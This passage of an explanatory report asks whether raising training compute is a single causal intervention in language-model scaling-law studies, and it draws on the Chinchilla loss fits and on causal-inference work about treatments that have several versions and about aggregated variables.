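# Is "more training compute" a well-defined intervention in scaling-law studies?

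## What do scaling-law studies change when they increase compute?

Scaling laws are curves that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate a machine-learning model's performance to its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's error falls as a power law in each of these quantities, as long as the other two do not limit performance. In a power law, every tenfold increase cuts the error by the same proportion. For compute, their fitted exponent of about 0.05 means a cut of about 11 per cent.

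Developers use curves like this to plan training runs, and forecasters use them to estimate what more compute will achieve. Both treat "more compute" as something a person could do, with its own effect. But training compute is a total that a developer can raise by using a bigger model or more text, and the developer can change many other things at the same time. Whether all these changes amount to one intervention is a causal question, and asking it requires terms from both machine learning and statistics.

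### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic (mostly matrix multiplications) with adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in a body of text, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts every parameter to make the correct token slightly more probable. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

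Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in all this. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. For a dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter on every token, there is a handy rule:

C ≈ 6ND

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* goes through the derivation matrix by matrix. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass needs two more matrix products of the same size, one to find how the error depends on the parameters and one to pass the error to the previous layer. These add 4 operations, for a total of 6. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

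It is only a rule of thumb, and two studies that both report "compute" may have counted different things. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, while the later study behind the Chinchilla model included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this difference, which matters most for small models. With Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, embeddings make up nearly a third of the parameters in a model with 12 layers and width 768 (the length of the list that represents each token), but only about 5 per cent in a model with 48 layers and width 1,600.

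The rule also leaves out the arithmetic of comparing each token with the others in its context. How To Scale Your Model estimates that, for a typical design with a width of about 8,000, this arithmetic equals the rest only when the context reaches about 64,000 tokens. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so N has to count only the parameters each token uses, which can be far fewer than the total.

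### Loss, benchmarks and the two stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training is whatever the developer does to the model afterwards, such as more training on examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check. The formula C ≈ 6ND, with D as the number of pretraining tokens, counts only pretraining compute.

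Most scaling-law studies measure pretraining loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. The unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about e⁻², or 14 per cent. The loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because longer tokens are harder to guess. Losses from models with different tokenizers are therefore not directly comparable.

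A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model gets right. MMLU, for instance, has exam-like questions in 57 subjects, and random guessing scores 25 per cent. Benchmark scores are closer than pretraining loss to what most people want to know, but they are harder to extrapolate. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that pretraining loss scales smoothly with model and dataset size, while attempts at scaling laws for benchmark scores have had mixed results.

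### A law for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed a formula for the loss after pretraining:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have on this kind of text, since no predictor can guess every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two extra terms shrink as N and D grow.

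Researchers choose the five constants to bring the predicted log loss as close as possible to the observed log loss across all runs, using a penalty that limits the influence of outlier runs. The original procedure starts a numerical search from each of 4,500 points on a grid and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this approach as still widely used and the choice of grid as entirely heuristic.

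The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published came from a search that had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, redid the fit. They did not have the original data, so they rebuilt 240 of the runs by reading positions and colours off a published figure, which fixes each loss to within about 0.01. Their result:

L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

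Doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the tokens shrinks the third by about 22 per cent. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens the three terms come to 1.817, 0.081 and 0.075, so nearly all of the predicted loss is the part that no amount of scale removes. Some of the constants are shaky. The standard error on B is 1,293, well over half of B itself, against 0.02 on each exponent and 0.03 on E. (A larger B with a slightly larger β gives almost the same curve over the range of the data, so the predictions are steadier than the constants.)

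These constants describe one way of training one kind of model on one mixture of text. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that some constants in their own fits depend on the tokenizer and so "do not have a fundamental meaning". *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a separate set of constants for every dataset and every choice of which runs to include. Anyone who uses the 2024 constants in a forecast about a current model is assuming that that model's data and methods behave like those of 2022.

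### Training recipes and scaling recipes

In this report, a training recipe is every controllable choice in training other than scale: the data, the architecture, the optimiser, the schedule and the post-training. König and colleagues define the term more broadly, as everything someone would need to replicate an individual run, including model size. Leaving scale out lets us say that a study changed the scale and kept the recipe.

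But researchers can't keep everything else fixed as scale grows. A learning rate (how much each training step changes the model's weights) that works well for a small model is usually too high for a large one, and the batch size may also need to change. A scaling recipe specifies how model size, data and settings change as compute grows.

The loss law depends on model size (N) and training tokens (D), but doesn't directly include compute (C). Drawing a curve of loss against compute therefore requires a rule for how N and D grow together, and different rules give different curves. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times bigger and used 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues would scale both by about 3.2 times. The 2024 refit implies a rule close to the second, with about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget. "Compute-optimal"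 training means choosing the N and D that give the lowest loss at each budget. A compute-optimal curve therefore describes the loss a developer would get by following that rule with the same training recipe at every budget.

### Two ways to get a compute curve

The first design is a controlled sweep. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens. In one part of the study, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each, so the budget and model size together determined the number of tokens. At each budget, loss first fell and then rose as model size increased. In another part, they trained each model size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest.

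Even here, the learning-rate schedule changed along with N and D. The learning rate falls over the course of a run, and Hoffmann and colleagues matched the length of that decline to the number of tokens because this gave the best final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model, which Hoffmann and colleagues think is part of why the two teams disagreed about how to split a compute budget. Money also limits how much compute a sweep can cover. The largest of the nine budgets was about 1/190 of the compute used to train Gopher, DeepMind's big model at the time.

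In the second design, a researcher collects published models from many developers instead of training new ones, records what is public about each model's scale and recipe, and regresses benchmark scores on those features. This is inexpensive and covers scales at which no university could afford to run experiments. But the developers chose the compute, data and methods together, and often don't disclose the details, so the high-compute models may differ from the low-compute ones in ways the researcher cannot see.

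### Some words from causal inference

The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) starts with Zeus, a patient who dies five days after a heart transplant. If we somehow knew that he would have lived without the transplant, we could say that it caused his death. The treatment is the action being compared, here having the transplant or not. The potential outcomes are what would happen to Zeus under each option. The causal effect is the difference between these outcomes, but we only ever see one of them.

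Training runs fit this scheme fairly well. The treatment is some change to a run, and the outcome is the loss or the benchmark score. The loss that the same project would have reached with ten times the compute is a potential outcome, which stays hypothetical until somebody pays for the run. (Unlike Zeus, a model can be trained again from scratch under the other option. At the frontier hardly anyone can afford to.) König and colleagues write the effect of a change a on an outcome y, for a recipe ψ, as

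τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ∅ means no change, and E here stands for an average over the random variation between repeated runs (it has nothing to do with the E in the loss law). They call this the recipe-specific treatment effect. The ψ matters because the same change may do more for one recipe than for another.

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. In *What is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart ask researchers to state it "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". "The slope of log loss on log compute" doesn't meet this standard, because it names a coefficient without specifying which runs to compare. "The change in loss from making this model ten times bigger, with the same data and number of tokens" meets it, or comes close.

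Confounding is an association between treatment and outcome that arises because something else influences both. Hernán and Robins give the example of a researcher who notices that when one pedestrian looks up at the sky, others do too. The pedestrians may be copying each other, or they may all be reacting to a loud noise overhead. Release date could similarly be a confounder among published models, because later models tend to use more training compute and also benefit from better data and methods.

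A controlled sweep largely removes this problem because the experimenters set N and D themselves, but it still leaves open what the treatment was. A sweep can measure the effect of growing a model by one scaling recipe without any confounding, and the result may still not predict the effect of using another recipe.

### Two runs on one budget

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training a new model, Chinchilla, and comparing it with Gopher. They give Gopher's training compute as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP and treat the two runs as equal in compute, but by the 6ND rule Chinchilla used about 17 per cent more.

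| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by the 6ND rule | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Optimiser | Adam | AdamW |
| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Batch size in tokens | 3 million, then 6 million | 1.5 million, then 3 million |
| MMLU accuracy | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on 4. The different split between parameters and tokens surely explains part of the gain. The 2024 refit, extrapolated far beyond the models it was fitted to, gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher's split and 1.97 for Chinchilla's. But Chinchilla also had a different optimiser, a slightly different tokenizer and different proportions of the same text sources. Hoffmann and colleagues say they switched to AdamW because it improved both the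 loss and downstream task performance. Two runs cannot show how much of the 7.6-point gain on MMLU came from each change.

Someone could increase Gopher's training compute tenfold by training a model of 2.8 trillion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens, or by keeping the 280 billion parameters and training on 3 trillion tokens. The refit predicts that loss would fall by about 0.028 nats in the first case and about 0.075 in the second. Starting from Chinchilla, the predicted drops are 0.045 for ten times the parameters and 0.043 for ten times the tokens. An instruction to train Gopher with ten times more compute therefore doesn't specify which change to make, or whether to keep Gopher's data and optimiser.

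## When does changing a total count as one intervention?

Statisticians usually avoid this problem by assuming that a treatment has no versions that lead to different outcomes. The assumption goes back to Jerzy Neyman in the 1930s. Donald Rubin later combined it with the assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, and called the pair the stable unit treatment value assumption. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) quotes Rubin's wording from 1986, that the outcome will be "the same no matter what mechanism is used to assign treatment". If the mechanism does change the outcome, the outcome under that treatment isn't one number, so no single difference can be called the treatment's effect.

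### Body weight and cholesterol

A long-running dispute over this assumption concerns obesity. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman criticised studies that compare the death rates of people with different body mass indexes and call the difference the effect of obesity. A person can reach a given weight by dieting or by exercising, and may live longer after one than after the other. Because the studies didn't specify the method, Hernán and Taubman considered "the effect of obesity" ill defined. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong 2022) explains that they expected lower mortality from exercise than from dieting, because the two have different side effects. They advised researchers who want to inform policy to study habits such as diet and exercise directly.

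Total cholesterol is a closer parallel to compute because it is a calculated sum. It consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which on the standard account protects against it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recall in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that early diet experiments contradicted each other for this reason. Higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, who made the example well known, call an intervention on such a total ambiguous. Dong points out that the ambiguity would remain even in a trial with no confounding or random error.

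### A notation for versions

VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write the treatment and its version separately. Y(a, k) is the outcome a unit would have under treatment a in version k. In their main example the treatment is surgery (a = 1) and the versions are three surgeons, so each patient has three potential outcomes under surgery: Y(1, 1), Y(1, 2) and Y(1, 3). The versions are harmless if

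Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

for every unit, every treatment a, and every pair of versions k and k′. This condition is treatment-variation irrelevance. It allows any number of surgeons, as long as every patient would do equally well with each of them.

For a training run, a is the amount of training compute, and k is the particular model size, number of tokens and training recipe that add up to it. The 2024 refit of the loss law gives a quick test. Here are three ways to spend Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP:

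| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.992 |

So the condition fails by about 0.02 nats. The same formula predicts that ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between model size and data, would lower the loss by only about 0.053 nats. Choosing one of the worse versions therefore raises the loss by more than a third of that amount, even though all three versions use the same data, architecture and optimiser.

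How much this matters depends on the question. VanderWeele, in the eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, treats ambiguity as a matter of degree and relative to the outcome. A coarser outcome can reduce it. All three losses in the table are 2.0 to one decimal place, so someone who needs no more precision can ignore the split. But the split matters to someone who cares how much computation the finished model uses, because the largest of the three models needs about 16 times as much arithmetic per token as the smallest.

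One could make every version a treatment of its own, and speak only of surgery by surgeon 2 or of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. VanderWeele and Hernán accept this where it is possible, but often the data don't record the version, and sometimes the person deciding has no control over it. A patient may choose surgery without choosing the surgeon. A health service can't have its best surgeon do all the operations. For such cases they define an overall effect:

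E[Y(a, K(a))] − E[Y(a\*, K(a\*))]

K(a) is the version of treatment a that a unit would have received under a, and a\* is the alternative treatment. Each patient gets the surgeon they would have had under that treatment, and E is the average over patients.

This quantity is meaningful for compute too. A funder who gives laboratories ten times more compute and leaves the technical choices to them wants to know how much better each laboratory's model would be if the laboratory spent the larger budget its own way. But the answer depends on how laboratories spend their budgets at the time. If they all switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for splitting compute to Hoffmann and colleagues', the overall effect of compute changes even though neural networks still work the same way.

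VanderWeele and Hernán warn that a claim like "treatment is on average better than control" always depends on how versions are currently assigned. Some version of the control may be better than some versions of the treatment, or even all of them. For example, under the 2024 refit, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens would have a slightly lower loss than Gopher (1.994 against 2.000) with 40 per cent less compute.

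### Budget first or recipe first

The overall effect presupposes that the laboratory gets a budget and then decides how to use it, just as a patient is assigned to surgery and then to a surgeon. Otherwise, K(a) doesn't make sense as the recipe this laboratory would have used with a different budget.

Often it happens the other way round. A team wants a model small enough to run on one machine, has a certain amount of text, picks a recipe, and then multiplies to find out what the run will cost. VanderWeele and Hernán treat this order separately. Their examples are variables that a researcher has made coarser, such as "exercises at least 30 minutes a day", where the actual number of minutes comes first and puts the person in one group or the other. (They admit that exercise could go either way, since a person might first decide to do at least half an hour and then how much more.)

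When the version comes first, comparing the two groups still has a causal meaning if the researcher adjusts for everything that influences both the version and the outcome. The comparison matches an imaginary trial in which each person in one arm gets a version drawn at random from those found among similar people in the upper group, and each person in the other arm gets one drawn the same way from the lower group. VanderWeele and Hernán apply this to loneliness in 229 older adults. People who scored above 35 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80 later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point depression scale, after adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier depression and other characteristics. The matching trial would have to assign degrees of loneliness at random, which nobody could do.

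The equivalent for compute would be a comparison of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and models trained with less. In the matching trial, each project in the higher-compute group would be given a complete recipe drawn at random from those that similar projects above 10²⁴ FLOP have used. That trial is at least physically possible, but it would answer a question few developers have, since a developer with a large budget doesn't choose a recipe at random.

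Even raising everyone to at least a given threshold leaves open how far to raise each one. VanderWeele and Hernán describe two versions used in an earlier study of exercise and heart disease. One raised everyone who exercised less than 30 minutes to exactly 30. The other gave each of them a duration drawn from similar people who already exercised 30 minutes or more. For training runs, both versions would get every small model to at least 10²⁴ FLOP, but the first would bring each to exactly that amount, while the second would spread them over the range of existing large models, some of which used 100 times more.

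### Pearl's defence of obesity

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal models, thinks Hernán and Taubman are wrong about obesity. If his objection also applies to compute, most of the difficulty in treating a change in the total as one intervention goes away.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues against confusing a state with the means of bringing it about. In his framework, a causal model is a set of equations, each giving one variable's value as a function of its causes. The expression do(obesity = x) means a hypothetical, minimal intervention that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, "especially the processes that respond to X" (here, obesity). The definition doesn't include diet or exercise, which are crude tools that change obesity but also have side effects. Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" adding 1 per cent of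 fat to a certain muscle without touching anything that people have to change to gain weight.

On this view, Rubin's assumption isn't needed. Consistency is the principle that a patient who took a treatment and recovered would also have recovered if someone had assigned them the same treatment. In Pearl's models, this follows from the definition of a counterfactual. It can seem to fail only when a researcher counts the side effects of the tool as effects of the state.

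Pearl's main example is gas pressure. In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, one can change the pressure P only by changing the volume V, the temperature T or the amount of gas n. Yet it makes sense to speak of the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is without saying whether someone pumped in more air or the tyre got hot. Pressure is the rate at which the gas transfers momentum to the wall, and "has life of its own". Pearl adds that by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, although doctors seem to find it worth measuring.

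There is also a practical reason to estimate the effect of something nobody can set directly. Governments can't set how much people smoke, only ban advertisements or raise taxes, but researchers still want the effect of smoking on cancer. The effect of advertising varies from one culture to another, while the effect of smoking is a fairly stable fact of biology that helps to predict the results of many policies. If smoking had no effect on cancer, nobody would need to study cigarette taxes as a way to prevent cancer. An earlier version on Pearl's blog (2015) has a comment with made-up numbers for obesity. If one unit of obesity by itself took 20 years off a person's life, finding a weight-loss method with few side effects would be worth a lot of effort, but if it took off a tenth of a year, the search would waste money.

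### Does the defence work for compute?

Forecasters would like to treat compute as Pearl treats smoking, as a stable cause whose effect they can estimate once and apply to many plans. This works when plans differ only in how they obtain the compute. If the same model goes through the same training, the loss doesn't depend on whether an investor or a government paid for the run, or on which country the chips are in, so forecasters can ignore those differences.

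The problem arises with model size (N) and data (D), because they are components of compute (6ND). Tsao and colleagues note that the relation between a total and its components is "definitional or constitutive, rather than causal", so no experiment can break it. An intervention could add fat to a muscle without changing the person's diet, but no intervention could make 6ND ten times bigger without changing N or D.

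A researcher could increase compute without changing the model or its loss by having the chips do every multiplication ten times and discard nine of the results. If this counts as the minimal intervention on compute, the effect of compute is zero. But by "more compute" people mean more arithmetic that contributes to training, such as adjusting more parameters or processing more text, and the effect depends on which of these the added arithmetic does.

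A calculated total can be a cause. Tyre pressure, for example, summarises the motions of many molecules, and it works as a cause because the tyre responds in the same way to every arrangement of molecules that gives the same pressure. In VanderWeele and Hernán's terms, these arrangements are versions that are irrelevant to how bumpy the ride is. By the same standard, the three versions of Chinchilla's budget are relevant if a difference of 0.02 nats matters.

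Dong's analysis distinguishes the two medical examples in the same way. Diet and exercise are what philosophers call ham-handed interventions on obesity, because they also affect mortality by routes that bypass obesity. The effect of obesity itself may still be well defined, and researchers may be able to recover it, for instance by estimating the direct effect of exercise on mortality and subtracting it. Hernán and Taubman's argument doesn't rule this out. Fat tissue might affect health in several very different ways, but that is a question for physiologists. Total cholesterol has no well-defined effect to recover, because even an ideal intervention to raise the total has to raise LDL or HDL.

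Compute is like cholesterol in this respect, and Pearl's text supports the comparison. Pearl concedes that body mass index is only a coarse proxy and that obesity should be described by a vector of several factors, and his defence applies to that vector. The counterpart in machine learning is a full specification of model size, tokens and recipe, which has a well-defined effect on loss. For a partly specified action such as "paint the wall red or blue", Pearl says the theory gives a range of values unless one adds further assumptions. "Train Gopher with ten times more compute" is an instruction of that kind. If neither the model nor the dataset may shrink, the range runs from the small gain of adding only parameters to the much larger gain of adding only tokens.

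Compute is still a milder case than total cholesterol, because a bigger model and more text both reduce the predicted loss, whereas LDL and HDL have opposite effects. More compute can raise the predicted loss only if either model size or the amount of text falls. A model with 28 trillion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens would use ten times Gopher's compute, and the refit gives it a loss of 2.13, worse than Gopher's 2.00. This example is far outside the range of the data, and no one would train such a model. Dong thinks researchers can reasonably keep an ambiguous variable when the ambiguity is small, because totals are often easier to measure and support more general claims. That is a fair argument for compute, which outsiders can often estimate when they know little else about a run, but its strength depends on how much the effects of realistic ways to increase compute differ.

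The constraint is also a problem when the total stays fixed. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, give the example of a day divided among work, exercise, sleep and other activities. The hours must add up to 24, so nobody can work more without doing less of something else, and the health effect of extra work can't be separated from the effect of, say, lost sleep. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments, each increase in model size likewise forces a cut in tokens, so the resulting curve shows the effect of trading data for size, not the effect of size alone.

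### The missing distribution

If a total can change only through its components, a claim about the effect of changing the total needs a rule for how the components change. Tsao and colleagues formally require such a rule. They write mainly about instrumental variables, a way of estimating effects from observational data, but they define the effect of a total before discussing how to estimate it.

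In their model, the total is A = α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ, and each component Aⱼ has its own effect βⱼ on the outcome. Setting A to a value a does not determine which combination of components produces it, so we also need a probability distribution over the components for each value of a. They call this the aggregate-constrained component intervention distribution, shortened here to "component distribution". They write that any causal claim about any total presupposes such a distribution, "even if it is generally left implicit".

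In the simplest case, component j rises on average by dⱼ when the total rises by one unit. The dⱼ have to satisfy α₁d₁ + … + αₖdₖ = 1, so that the parts add up to the total. The effect of the total is then

β₁d₁ + … + βₖdₖ

Suppose a total has two components with weights of 1 and effects of 1 and 2. Raising the total by one unit changes the outcome by 1 if the whole increase goes into the first component, by 2 if it all goes into the second, and by 1.5 if it is split evenly. If the first component rises by two units and the second falls by one, the total still rises by one unit but the outcome doesn't change. The β's are the same in every case. Only the d's differ, and they depend on how the person making the change divides it between the components.

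Tsao and colleagues set further conditions that a component distribution must meet before it can define an ordinary linear effect. First, the intervention must cut the components off from their usual causes. Otherwise a researcher could wait for cases in which the total happens to be high, and would mistake, in their words, "a sampling technique for an experimental intervention". Watching what large companies do with large budgets is sampling in this sense. Second, one more unit must have the same effect whatever the starting total. The effect of compute on loss doesn't meet this condition, since each additional FLOP reduces loss by less than the one before. They expect a total to be even more sensitive to how its components change when effects are non-linear.

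The component distribution doesn't matter in one case, which they call proportional aggregation. In this case, each component's effect is proportional to its weight in the total, so βⱼ = ταⱼ with the same τ for every component. Any way of adding one unit then changes the outcome by τ. They consider this a strong assumption. In a study of education and wages, it would mean that an extra year of kindergarten affects wages as much as an extra year of high school.

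Training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the same percentage increase in either raises compute equally. Proportional aggregation therefore requires that a small percentage increase in parameters reduce the loss by as much as the same percentage increase in tokens. By the 2024 refit of the loss law, this is almost exactly true for Chinchilla, where 10 per cent more parameters would cut the loss by 0.0027 nats and 10 per cent more tokens by 0.0026. It is not true for Gopher, where the corresponding figures are 0.0016 and 0.0045.

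The two effects are nearly equal at Chinchilla because its split is close to compute-optimal. If moving a little compute between parameters and tokens improved the loss, the split wouldn't be optimal, so at the optimal split the two effects must be equal. A developer at that split can add a little compute to either one and get the same result. This isn't true of large increases. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, an even split would cut the loss by about a fifth more than putting everything into parameters or everything into tokens. The equality also doesn't cover changes to the training recipe, such as the quality of the text, which isn't a term in the sum.

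### When a total can stand in for its parts

Rubenstein and colleagues ask when a model that contains only summary variables is a faithful causal model of the underlying system. They start with a detailed model, a function that calculates the summary variables from the detailed ones, and a list of allowed interventions on the details. Each allowed intervention must correspond to an intervention in the summary model. The summary model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention, intervening on the details and then calculating the summaries gives the same probability distribution as making the corresponding intervention directly in the summary model.

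Two detailed interventions that correspond to the same intervention on a total must therefore have the same consequences for every other variable in the summary model. Total cholesterol fails this condition because the two diets have different consequences. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that when many small causes act linearly on many small effects, the average cause works as a cause of the average effect, provided that each small cause makes the same total contribution. This result is close to proportional aggregation, though they derive it differently.

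Their framework adds the list of allowed interventions. A summary can be exact for a short list but not for a longer one. If a scaling recipe fixes the model size, number of tokens and settings for each compute budget, and no other interventions are allowed, then no two allowed interventions use the same amount of compute. They therefore can't produce different losses at the same compute, and a model containing only compute and loss can be faithful. If a second recipe is also allowed, the two will generally produce different losses at the same compute. Whether compute can act as a single cause therefore depends partly on what developers are free to do.

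Janzing and Garrido Mejia are less hopeful about summary variables in everyday use. They think the effect of a change often depends so heavily on how someone makes it that it's hard to find even a weak consistency condition that holds. In one of their examples, a household uses less electricity in a given hour because someone has agreed not to start the dishwasher. Whether consumption rises later depends on whether that person washes the dishes by hand or runs the machine in the evening. Compute is easier in one respect, because a developer can write down a rule for changing it and follow that rule.

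### Three reasons why two studies might disagree

If two laboratories each report gains from ten times more compute and one gain is twice the other, ambiguity about what "more compute" means is only one possible explanation.

One laboratory may have added parameters while the other added tokens. The intervention is then ambiguous, and both results can be correct. More data or better statistics wouldn't make the results agree, because they are effects of different changes. Researchers have to specify which change they mean to remove the ambiguity.

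The comparison may also be confounded, meaning that something else influenced both the compute and the result. Confounders are more numerous than usual when a treatment has several versions. VanderWeele and Hernán give the example of a health plan that affects both whether a patient has surgery and which surgeon operates. Even if the plan has no other influence on survival, anyone estimating the overall effect of surgery must adjust for it. A laboratory's wealth could be a confounder in the same way. It buys both more compute and better data, so rich laboratories' models differ from poor ones' in more than compute, even if money improves models in no other way. Comparing two fully specified versions does not require adjusting for wealth, because the specification already includes everything the money bought.

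The third possibility is that the laboratories made the same change to different models. Training on ten times as many tokens, for instance, would help Gopher much more than Chinchilla. Both interventions are clear and neither result needs correcting. The effect varies with the setting, so researchers have to state which setting their number applies to.

Randomly assigning budgets to laboratories would remove the confounding but leave the different versions of the intervention in place. The result would be an overall effect, averaged over the laboratories' spending habits and starting points. Statistical adjustment can make matters worse. Dong shows that if X is the sum of X₁ and X₂, holding X₁ fixed turns an intervention on X into an intervention on X₂. In the same way, a researcher who controls for the number of tokens while studying compute ends up measuring the effect of model size, because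 when the number of tokens D is fixed, 6ND can change only through the model size N.

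## What does a fitted compute slope average over?

Fitting a line to many training runs gives one compute slope, even if some runs used their extra compute for bigger models and others for more tokens. If nothing confounds the data, so that the runs differ only in model size and number of tokens, the slope is a weighted average of the effects of those two changes. The weights depend on which runs are in the dataset, and one weight can be negative.

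### Homework, music and sport

Economists face this problem whenever their treatment is a sum. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who looks only at how many of three activities (homework, music lessons and sport) each child does. A child's sub-treatment vector lists which activities the child does, so (1,0,0) is homework only and (0,1,1) is music and sport. Totals of one and two can each come from three different vectors.

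Comparing (1,1,0) with (1,0,0) is congruent, because the first child does everything the second does and one thing more. Comparing (0,1,1) with (1,0,0) is incongruent, because homework falls even though the total still rises by one.

Suppose the activities were assigned at random, and the researcher subtracts the average outcome of the one-activity children from that of the two-activity children. To read the difference as the effect of one more activity, we have to pair vectors from the two groups, and the data don't determine the pairing. If all the vectors are equally common within their group, we could put a weight of 1/6 on each of the six congruent pairs, or 1/3 on each of the three incongruent pairs. Both give the same difference in averages, which is what Caetano and colleagues mean when they say the weights are not unique.

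Sometimes no fully congruent reading is available. Suppose 80 per cent of the one-activity children do only homework, while 80 per cent of the two-activity children do music and sport. Only 20 per cent of the two-activity children do any homework, so at least 60 per cent of the weight must fall on comparing music and sport with homework.

An incongruent comparison mixes an addition with a swap. For example, going from homework alone to music and sport means adding music and replacing homework with sport. The effect of the swap is the benefit of sport minus the benefit of homework. With enough of these comparisons, the measured effect of "one more activity" can therefore be negative even if every activity is good for every child. With three yes-or-no activities, 3 of the 15 possible comparisons between neighbouring totals are incongruent, and with five activities, 130 of 210 are.

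Caetano and colleagues then analyse real data on 214 American children from poorer families. The total is weekly hours of lessons, organised sport, volunteering and before- or after-school programmes, rounded to half-hours. The outcome is an index of social and behavioural skills with a standard deviation of 1. For each half-hour step, they calculate the smallest share of weight that must go to incongruent comparisons. This share is zero for steps up to one hour, then 38, 34 and 40 per cent for the next three steps, and 100 per cent for the step from 2.5 to 3 hours.

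The average difference per half-hour step is −0.040 (standard error 0.035). Averaging only the congruent comparisons gives −0.087 (standard error 0.063), about twice as large. At the step to 2.5 hours, this restriction changes the sign of the difference, from +0.103 to −0.237. The estimates are noisy, and Caetano and colleagues don't present them as causal because they used no control variables. The last step has no congruent comparisons, so the second average omits it. But both averages come from the same children, so the gap between them comes from the choice of comparisons.

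### Turning compute into a sum

Logarithms turn the product C = 6ND into a sum:

log C = log 6 + log N + log D

Call the two varying parts x₁ = log N and x₂ = log D, and their total X. Suppose the loss is linear in them:

loss = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise

Here β₁ is the effect of raising log N by one unit with the tokens fixed, and β₂ the effect of raising log D by one unit with the parameters fixed. The noise is unrelated to either. A researcher who regresses loss on X alone gets Cov(loss, X)/Var(X), where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. Substituting the equation for loss gives

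slope = β₁ × Cov(x₁, X)/Var(X) + β₂ × Cov(x₂, X)/Var(X)

Each component's effect gets the weight Cov(xₖ, X)/Var(X). The weights add up to 1 because the two covariances add up to Var(X), but one weight can be negative. This happens when a component tends to fall as the total X rises, which requires its covariance with the other component to be negative and larger in magnitude than its own variance.

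Here is an invented example, with logs to base 2 so that one unit is a doubling. Let the variance of log N be 1, the variance of log D be 4, and their covariance −1.5. The variance of the total is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. The weight on parameters is (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25, and the weight on tokens is (4 − 1.5)/2 = 1.25. Suppose each doubling of parameters really lowers the loss by 0.10 nats and each doubling of tokens lowers it by 0.02. Then the fitted slope is

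(−0.25 × −0.10) + (1.25 × −0.02) = 0.025 − 0.025 = 0

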